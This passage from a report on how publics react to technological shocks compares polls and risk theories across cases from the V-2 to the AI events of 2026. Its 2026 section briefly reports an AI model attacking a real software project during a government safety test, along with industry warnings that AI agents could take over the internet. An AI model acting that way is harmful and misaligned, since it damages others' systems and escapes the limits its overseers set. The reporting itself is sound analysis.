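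Pew changed its wording after 2021. The first version explained that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Later versions asked simply about AI. The small difference between 2021 and 2022 is therefore hard to interpret, since the new wording could have hidden a real change or produced a false one. The wording change cannot explain the later jump of 14 points, because Pew used the same wording before and after the jump. A change in interview method cannot explain it either, because Pew began adding telephone interviews only after June 2024.

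Most of the people who joined the concerned group probably came from those who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell by 10 points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. People who moved from "equally" to "more concerned" may still find much of AI exciting and do not necessarily oppose it. The question can also miss changes in particular worries. Overall concern barely moved between August 2024 and June 2026, but the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 percent.

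The polling company Ipsos found a similar jump in other countries. Stanford HAI reports that across the countries surveyed, the share of people who said that products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39 percent in the 2022 edition of the poll to 52 percent in the 2023 edition. Nervousness rose in every country that Ipsos surveyed both times, by as much as 24 points in Italy. Ipsos' article *AI is making the world more nervous* says the two surveys were 18 months apart. The second took place in May and June 2023, so the first must have taken place about a year before ChatGPT's release.

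Yet people's overall view of AI did not worsen. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose slightly, from 52 to 54 percent, between the same two surveys. By 2025 it had reached 59 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while nervousness was again at 52 percent. Ipsos changed the set of countries from year to year, so differences of a point or two mean little. Ipsos says in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) that attitudes have changed little since the sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and that many people are both excited and nervous.

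A smaller American study suggests that people's views of what AI could become changed more than their wish to stop it. In March 2021 and April 2023, Jason Jones and Steven Skiena asked samples of nearly 500 adults about a computer able to do any intellectual task a human can. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that the second sample believed more strongly that such a system was possible and objected more strongly to giving it human rights. Both samples weakly favoured building it, with no significant change. The samples were small enough that the researchers could easily have missed a modest shift. They also recruited the second sample through a different online service, because Google had closed the first, and the two may attract different people.

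Meanwhile, use of AI kept growing. In a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, summarised by Stanford HAI, 58 percent of employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work at least semi-regularly. The survey was online and probably overstates use in some poorer countries, where it reached mainly educated city-dwellers. Even allowing generously for that, people adapted to AI on a large scale while about half the public remained nervous.

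### Why the results seem to conflict

The findings of the Dutch panel and the Swiss and American surveys are easier to reconcile when one compares what the researchers asked and when. Taken alone, the Dutch panel could suggest that the public took ChatGPT calmly, and the Swiss and American surveys could suggest that it caused alarm.

| | Subject | Period | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | ChatGPT | First two months | Users who chose to tweet |
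| Dubèl and colleagues | ChatGPT | January–October 2023 | The same people, if aware of it |
| Baumann and colleagues | AI that makes decisions | Early 2022 and summer 2023 | Two separate samples |
| Pew Research Center | AI in daily life | 2021–2026 | Successive national surveys |
| Ipsos figures in Stanford HAI | AI products and services | About 18 months to mid-2023 | Successive surveys in many countries |

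Opinion of a product can differ from opinion of the technology behind it. Someone may enjoy asking ChatGPT for recipes but not want software to decide who leaves prison, without having changed their mind about either. The more favourable results come from the two studies of ChatGPT itself, while the rise in concern appears in surveys about AI in general.

The studies also cover different periods. The tweets and the Dutch interviews date from after the release, so neither study could detect a change that happened when people first heard the news. The Swiss and Ipsos surveys began long before the release, so they could detect such a change. But each had only one later measurement in 2023, so they could not detect a recovery during that year like the one the Dutch panel suggests.

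The studies also differed in whom they surveyed and how they measured change. Dubèl and colleagues mostly compared people's answers with their own earlier ones and excluded anyone who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, whereas the repeated surveys included such people. If unease about AI grew mainly among people who paid little attention to ChatGPT, a national survey would detect it, but Dubèl and colleagues' panel would miss much of it. The Swiss result on education is consistent with this explanation.

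The Ipsos figures for the Netherlands are the best sign that the apparent conflict is not real. Between the two surveys, Dutch nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points, while the share who thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 33 to 43 percent. Either question alone would have given a misleading picture of how Dutch opinion had changed.

### What caused the rise in concern

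None of these studies isolates the effect of ChatGPT's release, because no randomly chosen group went without it in 2023 to serve as a comparison. People who learned of it late are a poor substitute, because they had different levels of education and followed different news than people who learned of it early.

The timing of the earlier measurements is not ideal either. The Swiss survey and the Ipsos poll had baselines about a year old when ChatGPT was released, so both intervals also include the arrival of popular image generators in 2022. Pew's December survey was much closer to the release but came two weeks after it. By the following summer, Microsoft had launched its own chatbot, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and politicians and researchers were arguing in public about whether to restrict such systems. Any of these could have raised concern.

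Three survey series, from Switzerland, the United States and a large group of other countries, changed in the same direction between their last survey before 2023 and the middle of that year. The two that continued then levelled off. The timing means that the sudden attention to generative AI probably had something to do with the change. Pew's dates suggest that most of the American increase came after the first two weeks, when ChatGPT was no longer just a new program to play with but a subject of news and argument. They don't show how much of the concern came from using ChatGPT and how much from hearing about it. To measure that, researchers would have needed a panel that was already answering questions about AI in the autumn of 2022, with a record of who then tried ChatGPT and what they had read about it.

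## AI incidents and warnings in 2026: how American opinion moved

Americans had been hearing warnings about AI for at least three years before the incidents and public appeals of 2026. In 2023, more than four in ten liberals and conservatives were already concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unlike the atomic bomb, the events of 2026 therefore came after public warnings, although hardly anyone could have predicted the particular incidents. Pollsters were also asking about AI every few weeks, so their polls measured opinion both before and after the events.

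### Events from July to November

In July, a model made by the American company Anthropic attacked a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, the institute described its investigation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

In September the warnings came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the field and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).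 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

President Trump replied that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. He opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The companies had not yet worked out how to slow down together, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described as the harder part.

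Between 11 and 17 November, a series of computer failures disrupted email, air travel, banking and a classified government network. Many people online blamed AI.

### The polls on the same timeline

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026 that used random samples. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Quinnipiac University telephoned random numbers, while Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania used online panels with randomly recruited members.

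Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its own panel, only 3 percent did. YouGov (2026) selects respondents to be representative, but it draws them from an opt-in panel, so its figures need more caution than the others.

Most of these polls cannot be compared with one another because their wording differs. In March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, only 39 percent said AI did more harm than good in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University. Americans had not warmed to AI between the two polls; the figure was lower because Gallup offered "equal amounts of harm and good"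 as an answer, which 52 percent chose.

Close agreement between pollsters can mislead too. In February, 63 percent of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In late September, after the company leaders' appeal, 64 percent said it was developing too fast in a poll by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, summarised in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Their similarity therefore does not show that the appeal had no effect.

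Several other pollsters asked about AI that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how serious respondents thought the risks were. The Quinnipiac University Poll published a second release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 percent of respondents said very concerned and 35 percent said somewhat concerned. The last poll in the series, Economist/YouGov (2026), followed the November outages.

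| 2026 | Poll or event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center, 5,119 adults | 63% said AI was advancing too quickly |
| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac University Poll, 1,397 adults | 55% expected more harm than good in their daily lives |
| 4–11 May | Gallup and Bentley, 3,270 adults | 39% said AI did more harm than good |
| July | *AI model attacks a software project in a test* | |
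| 12 September | *Heads of AI companies call for a slower pace* | |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | Risks "very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast |
| 30 September (release) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 53% expected more harm than good; 73% were concerned about human survival |
| 9–13 October | Ipsos, 2,545 adults | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |
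| 11–17 November | *Technology outages* | |
| 20–23 November | Economist/YouGov, 1,623 citizens | About two-thirds thought major outages had become more frequent |

### What rose before the warnings

The clearest increases in concern came before any of these events. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

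In Gallup's annual survey, the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in May 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40 percent after two lower years. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36 to 47 percent, well above the 30 percent of 2023. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly slipped from 31 to 27 percent.

The July test, the September appeal and the November outages cannot have caused changes that people had already reported by May. The cause was more gradual and probably included fear for jobs.

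Quinnipiac provides the best evidence of what happened next because it repeated its March question about harm in September. The result was 53 percent, down from 55, a difference smaller than the March poll's sampling error. The industry's appeal therefore had no visible effect on this measure. However, the question was about people's own daily lives, and someone might start to fear for humanity while still expecting AI to help with their emails. That could also be why YouGov, which asked how serious the risks were, described concerns as "rising quickly" in the same month.

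Seventy-three percent of respondents were concerned about human survival, but a single measurement cannot show that the September warnings alarmed anyone. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said AI agents acting on their own.

Even a clear jump in September would have been hard to attribute to the appeal. The midterm elections were approaching, and the data centres that run AI had become an issue in several major races. Company leaders may have been responding to public concern as well as adding to it. As with Three Mile Island and ChatGPT, there was no comparison group that had missed the news. Three-quarters of the public also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who were now giving the warnings.

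By June, some pollsters expected that opinion would shift quickly once a theoretical danger became real. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, its director of political data made a comparison with abortion, saying that polls had not shown how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. The Quinnipiac result does not contradict that expectation, since a warning from a chief executive is not the kind of crisis the pollsters had in mind.

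### More users and more distrust

While opinion of AI worsened, more people used it. In Pew's February survey, 49 percent of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. In 2024 Pew had asked a broader question, whether people had ever used one, so the real increase was probably larger. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent.

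Many Americans have used AI without trusting it much. In a mid-February poll, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent had used AI and 58 percent had little or no trust in it, so the two groups must overlap by at least 21 percent of the public. Young adults are among the most likely to use chatbots, yet 48 percent of those under 30 told Pew that AI would have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over.

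As in 2023, people seem to judge chatbots separately from AI as a whole. Thirty percent of adults told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

One survey suggests that people may have begun to use AI less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 adults how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. The share answering "almost every day" fell from 22 percent in February and March to 16 percent in June and July, and the share answering "never" rose from 16 to 21 percent. Chance would not readily explain either change.

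The summer holidays are a simpler explanation than fear for the fall in near-daily use. Students and teachers were on holiday for much of the second period, and near-daily use fell most among people under 30, from 25 to 14 percent. It fell by 5 points among Democrats and by 8 among Republicans, whereas Democrats should have cut back more if worry were the cause, since they had become more worried. The decline also cannot be a response to the September appeal, because the second round of interviews ended on 19 July. A third round in winter would help to show whether the decline was seasonal.

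### How the party gap reversed

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the two parties were level, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. A year later, Democrats were more likely to feel this way. Other repeated survey questions show similar reversals.

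| Share giving this answer | Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | June 2025 to June 2026 | 50% to 49% | 51% to 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 2024 to February 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | 2024 to February 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% |
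| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov; conservatives and liberals) | 2023 to September 2026 | 45% to 44% | 42% to 61% |

Worry about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. A national average would have hidden this difference, showing only a moderate rise.

The obvious cause of the change in confidence in government is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Trump's support for rapid AI development may explain some of the rest. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI. Democrats may have come to see fast development as his policy, and Republicans may have become more willing to accept it for the same reason. But the polls did not ask people why their views had changed, and some of the shift may come from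 people changing parties but keeping their opinions.

The reversal had begun by June at the latest, so the September warnings did not start it, though they may have widened the gap between the parties. In late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but AP-NORC's figures do not show how large the gap was in August.

Americans' use of AI does not follow their worry about it very closely. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61 percent of very conservative Americans. But only 18 percent of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28 percent of the very conservative.

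Republicans and Democrats still agreed on much about AI. Majorities of both thought it was moving too fast, and similar shares wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of adults said they trusted neither.

### The November outages

On 11 November an outage cut off Microsoft's email and other office tools around the world. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase's customers had trouble moving money on 16 November, and the next day Apple's services and an internal network at the National Security Agency went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of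 a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

Each had a more ordinary explanation. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said heavy traffic and reduced server capacity had made the problem worse. The aviation agency said a flood of network traffic had overwhelmed old equipment. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

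People online "immediately pointed fingers toward an AI agent doomsday" after the outages, Walker (2026) writes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. Microsoft said its outage had not come from "AI / agents". Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that these were cascading failures, a problem decades older than AI coding tools. She compared them to a broken traffic light that backs up cars at one junction, sends drivers onto side streets and soon jams the whole district.

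Amodei's September warning may have made AI an easy explanation for the outages. He had said that AI agents might take over the internet within six months, and two months later parts of the internet stopped working. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who remembered his warning were quicker to blame AI.

AI did have an indirect role in at least one outage. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes, which can themselves cause failures. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this was how an outage at the NSA had happened. People who blamed AI for that outage were therefore partly right, though the immediate cause was an engineer installing a fix rather than a rogue AI agent.

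The public was also half right about how often systems were failing. About two-thirds of Americans thought major outages had been happening more often than usual, according to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often*. Downdetector, a website where users report outages, received nearly 6 million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it had counted three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

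Official denials did not persuade everyone. WJCT News' *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) reported on 18 November that there was no sign of coordination, but that many people were still wondering. A week later, 46 percent of voters surveyed in Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* thought the failures were no coincidence. Some of them may have suspected hackers, a foreign government or a shared technical cause, so the figure does not show how many blamed AI. The evidence that people blamed AI comes mainly from social media.

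In YouGov's poll, 65 percent of respondents were worried about cyberattacks and 27 percent were very worried. The interviews ended on 23 November, the day before news broke that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, so the answers were not a reaction to that news.

### Whether any of this was panic

When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens in the spring to choose words for their feelings about AI, the most popular were "cautious", at 54 percent, and "concerned", at 47. Some headlines in September made the public sound panicked. In the middle of that month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least some real risk of that outcome. Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll on the same question under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified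 of AI*. But people can see a risk without being terrified, as the 1946 interviews about the atomic bomb showed.

People's actions are better evidence than their answers to polls, but there was little action to record. A small group held up signs outside New York's City Hall in the autumn, before a council hearing on AI safety. Half of adults did not use chatbots in February, but that share had been shrinking for years, so most of them had probably never started using chatbots, rather than quit in alarm. The summer decline in Annenberg's figures may be seasonal. National polls are no help in measuring violence, because a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly miss anything done by a few dozen people.

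The outages were the most likely to cause panic, because they affected people's money, work and travel at once. McMillan (2026), in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, reports that an internet analyst described the mood online as "hysteria". The most dramatic behaviour McMillan reports is a woman asking a friend in computer security whether she should change all her passwords. He told her to "calm down and carry on". Grantham-Philips and colleagues found annoyance, confusion, conspiracy theories and jokes on social media. Asking an expert for advice and joking about a grounded flight do not harm anyone, so neither counts as panic.

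In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Moral panic is a closer fit, but only a partial one. Concern was widespread, and distrust of AI companies' leaders was close to hostility. But people disagreed about what the threat was, and concern had been high for three years, much longer than a moral panic usually lasts. A moral panic also involves exaggerating the danger, and nobody can show that the public did this when the heads of the companies were themselves describing the danger in such strong terms.

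Individual respondents often sounded resigned. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down his motorway day and night, and mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. The fruit picker had said much the same about the atomic bomb 80 years earlier.

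## What predicts panic, denial or adaptation

None of the seven shocks caused mass panic, but reactions ranged from leaving home to barely noticing. The table compares the conditions people faced with what most of them did. The atomic bomb has two rows because people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki suffered the attacks, while Americans only heard about them.

| Case | Missing warning | Physical closeness | Personal control | Owner of the technology | Official statements | Main public response | Main elite response |
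|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2, London | Secret, though rumoured | Under attack | Little | Enemy state | Two months of silence, then partial news | Fear, correct guesses, carrying on | Secrecy, partly from fear of panic |
| Atomic bomb, Japan | Secret | Under attack | Almost none | Enemy state | Vague, then censored | Terror, flight from fire, return to search | Censorship |
| Atomic bomb, United States | Secret | Distant | Almost none | Own government | Confident at first, later disputed by scientists | Approval, then avoidance | Scientists alarmed, officials reassuring |
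| Sputnik | Announced but unnoticed | Distant | Almost none | Rival state | Contradictory | Mostly calm | Alarm, new agencies |
| Three Mile Island | Officially near-impossible | Close for residents only | High for residents, who could leave | Private utility | Contradictory | Precautionary flight nearby, lower support elsewhere | Confusion, then stricter rules |
| Dolly | Foreseen by a few specialists | No danger | Not needed | Research institute and company | Mostly consistent | Moral rejection of human cloning | Bans and calls for bans |
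| ChatGPT | Foreseen by specialists | No physical danger | High over own use | Private company | Divided | Use, with growing concern about AI | Investment, calls for a moratorium |
| AI incidents of 2026 | General warnings, particular events unforeseen | Mostly distant | Low | Private companies | Contradictory | Concern, resignation, continued use | Split over a slowdown |

Several entries in the table are judgements. For example, personal control means control over one's own exposure, and a Londoner who could move to the country arguably had more than a little. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each event turned out, which makes it easy to find conditions that seem to explain the outcome.

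### When people do panic

None of the seven cases involved panic, so they cannot show what causes it, but research on fires and disasters provides more evidence. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four conditions that usually have to occur together for people to panic: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing fast, flight seems to be the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance.

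Families near Three Mile Island had open roads and relatives to stay with. A V-2 exploded before anyone could hear it coming, so nobody had time to run for an exit. Some people in Hiroshima probably did face all four conditions as the fires spread, but many of them died before anyone could interview them. In the other cases, most people heard the news from a safe distance and had nothing to escape.

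Researchers who use "panic" to mean fear report far more of it. In *Panic, Psycho-Behavioral Responses, and Risk Perception*, a survey from the earliest stage of the Covid-19 pandemic in China, the rate was 23 percent, compared with 5.6 to 13.2 percent in studies from before the pandemic. *Research on influencing factors of public panic during infectious disease pandemics* defines panic as "an acute, often disproportionate fear and anxiety reaction". By that definition, many of the people who left their homes in Pennsylvania panicked, even if they behaved sensibly. *Can We Agree on Panic?* (2025) distinguishes five meanings of the word, from a psychiatric attack to the general insecurity of a whole society, so two studies can report very different rates even when they describe the same behavior.

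### Closeness and something useful to do

Closeness to the danger predicts fear and flight better than any other factor in the table. Around Three Mile Island, people who lived nearer the plant were more distressed and more likely to leave. This comparison is unusually good because everyone in it faced the same accident and heard much the same news.

Distance from a danger can help predict who will be frightened, but it works less well for London, where evacuees kept returning while rockets were still falling. It does not predict what people will think is wrong. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, nine in ten Americans condemned human cloning even though they were not near any danger.

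Evacuation rates are hard to compare across disasters. Slides from the Potomac Institute list up to 800,000 evacuees, or 80 percent, after the 1984 poison gas leak at Bhopal in India, and about 150,000, or 40 percent, at Three Mile Island. They give only 20 percent for Chernobyl, a far worse accident than Three Mile Island. The percentages probably depend a good deal on how large an area the compilers counted, though the rate at Bhopal may also have been higher because people there could see others dying.

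People who can do something useful about a danger tend to do it. A family in Pennsylvania, facing a frightening technology it poorly understood, could drive to relatives for five days. Americans in 1946 poorly understood the atomic bomb too, but they could do nothing about it, and many gave this as a reason not to worry.

The polls of 2026 are harder to reconcile with this. The Minnesota truck driver saw nothing he could do to control AI, and probably few others did either, yet 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If helplessness made people put a danger out of mind, that figure should have been lower. However, the 1946 interviewers asked people how worried they were, while the later poll asked about their concern over a possibility. Someone can truthfully answer "very concerned" and then not think about it again for weeks. Efficacy may therefore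 be a better predictor of what people do about a danger than of what they tell a pollster. Psychologists have tested it more directly in experiments with frightening messages.

### Contradictory statements and distrust

Most of the people who left the Three Mile Island area had found the official information confusing. After Sputnik, American officials and generals also contradicted one another, but the public stayed fairly calm.

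Earlier fear may explain the difference. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that public disputes among experts make people less sure that anyone understands the hazard and less willing to believe official spokespersons. They expect concern to grow if people already fear the risk. Families living beside a damaged reactor had good reason to fear radiation, whereas few Americans seem to have been afraid of a satellite. The evacuation also suggests that contradictory statements add to existing fear more than they create it, since people farther from the plant heard the same statements but were less likely to leave.

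Distrust predicts later opposition better than it predicts the first reaction. Three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, when most residents were no longer acutely distressed, nearby voters opposed restarting the undamaged reactor. Part of their distrust came from the accident, so that part cannot explain why people left on the first weekend.

AI does not fit this pattern, since many Americans use it without trusting it. People who distrust a company can still try its chatbot for writing letters and stop if they dislike it, a choice that people living near a reactor do not have. Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI also changed with the party in power, so some of what pollsters record as trust has little to do with the technology.

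### First-hand use and money

Ordinary people could try the technology only in the two AI cases, so there is no way to separate the effect of using it from the effects of other features peculiar to AI. In 2023, studies of ChatGPT found milder opinions than surveys about AI in general, as one would expect if trying the chatbot reassured people. But people chose whether to use it, and many users may have viewed it favourably before they tried it.

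Kasperson and colleagues point out that direct experience can either reassure people or alarm them. Driving makes most people less worried about cars, while living through a flood makes people more worried about floods. Young Americans are among the most likely to use chatbots, yet they are also more likely than older people to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. Using a chatbot seems to inform people's opinion of that chatbot much more than their opinion of what AI will do to everyone else.

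People whose jobs AI could affect most were generally more positive about it than people in other jobs, and many of them probably expected it to help with their work. Illustrators, however, were far more negative on Twitter than any other occupation, possibly because they saw AI as a threat to their income.

Economic interest explains the behaviour of issue makers rather better. Defence firms and rocket engineers stood to gain from alarm about Sputnik, and David Lilienthal, whose agency promoted atomic energy, wanted talk about the bomb to be less frightening. They may all have believed what they said. But a stake in an issue gives people a reason to keep speaking after others have lost interest, and reporters and officials can then mistake their views for the public's.

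### Familiar categories

The image of a copied person was familiar before Dolly the sheep was born, which may be why most Americans had a firm opinion on human cloning within days of the news. According to the idea of collective symbolic coping, a familiar image like this should help a public settle on one interpretation.

People usually have several categories to choose from, which makes their reactions hard to predict. An American who heard news of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945 could think of it as revenge for Pearl Harbor, a triumph of industry or Frankenstein's monster. Each category suggested a different reaction, and no one could have known beforehand which would be most popular. In Nagasaki, the familiar category of an ordinary bomb was wrong, and survivors could believe in it only until they saw the rest of the city.

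Anchoring describes well how people first talk about a new technology. To predict reactions with it, researchers would have to record which images were in circulation before the event and say beforehand which one people would adopt.

### Slovic's psychometric model

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon began asking people to rate hazards as different as nuclear power, handguns and food colouring. Their approach is called *psychometric* because it measures perceptions with rating scales. In a larger study they collected more than 50,000 ratings of 90 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether it could kill many at once, whether its effects are delayed and whether scientists understand it.

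The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and applied *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that people considered uncontrollable also tended to score as catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and dangerous to future generations. A single factor, *dread*, could stand in for all of these. Another group of scales covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood, and Slovic's team called this factor *unknown risk*. A hazard's score on either factor is a weighted sum:

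score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₈z₁₈

Each z is the hazard's average rating on one characteristic, adjusted so that all the scales have the same spread, and each w is the weight of that characteristic in the factor. For dread, the weight on uncontrollability is large and the weight on newness is small. Each hazard can then be plotted on a map by its two scores. Nuclear power scores high on both factors, handguns score high on dread but are well understood, and microwave ovens scored low on dread but seemed unfamiliar.

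According to the model, the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people judge it to be and the more strictly they want it regulated. Both factors also affect what Kasperson and colleagues call an accident's *signal value*, meaning what people think it reveals about future dangers. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, but a small reactor accident can cause a great deal of alarm because people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

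The model predicts demands for control well. Many Americans wanted an international ban on atomic bombs in 1945, and majorities later backed both a temporary halt to new nuclear plants and independent safety standards for AI companies.

The model is worse at predicting worry. The atomic bomb must have scored close to the maximum on dread, but only a quarter of Americans admitted in 1946 to being worried about it. Most people had accepted that the danger was very real, so the model may be right about how they judged the risk but a poor guide to how often they thought about it. The model applies to almost nothing about the reaction to Dolly. She was no danger to anyone, and scales for rating hazards barely measure whether people think something is wrong even when it is safe.

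The reasoning may also be circular, because nobody rated the V-2, the bomb or Sputnik on these scales at the time. Their places on the map are guesses by people who know how the public reacted. Three Mile Island is the one early case with ratings from about the right date. Repeating the ratings in 1987 gave similar results, but support for new nuclear plants had dropped sharply in 1979 and then partly recovered. A fairly stable score cannot explain such quick changes, and averages for each hazard cannot explain why one household left and the people next door stayed.

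### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why an accident that does little physical harm can have enormous consequences. Three Mile Island was one of their main examples. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which a signal passes from a source through transmitters to a receiver, and each can strengthen it, weaken it or add to it. In their account, scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners, groups of friends and each person who hears the news all act as "stations" that can change the signal in these ways.

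Amplification happens in two stages. As information spreads, its effect depends on its volume, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it carries, such as a mushroom cloud. People then interpret it using mental shortcuts, their values and the views of their group. They ask what the event reveals about future dangers, and may shun a place or product associated with it.

People's reactions affect sales, regulation and trust, and others then react to those effects. Kasperson and colleagues compare this to ripples on a pond. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of a famous cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but then worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. A reaction can also increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island,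 operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

Sputnik fits the theory well, at least in Washington, where senators and editors treated a harmless satellite as proof of Soviet superiority in missiles. The exaggerated rumours about the V-2 also fit, since they spread by word of mouth while newspapers published nothing about it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, who had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain and found that this amplified the perceived risk.

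The Dutch study of ChatGPT only partly fits this account, because press coverage made more people aware of the chatbot but its tone had no detectable effect on opinions. The American reaction to the atomic bomb fits even less well. By 1946, Americans had heard dramatic accounts of the bomb for a year, with much expert dispute and powerful symbols, yet most said they worried little or not at all.

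Kasperson and colleagues call the public's low interest in smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt *attenuation*. A theory that covers both amplification and attenuation can describe any outcome after the fact, but to predict one, it would have to specify which will happen and when. They acknowledged this, offering a "fledgling conceptual framework" and saying it remained to be seen whether it could predict particular reactions.

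They also reject the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts. Yet the reaction to Three Mile Island looks amplified only when compared with the experts' estimate that the released radiation would probably kill no one. There was no agreed estimate for the AI warnings of 2026, so nobody could say whether the public was amplifying the danger or playing it down.

### Do elites panic about panic?

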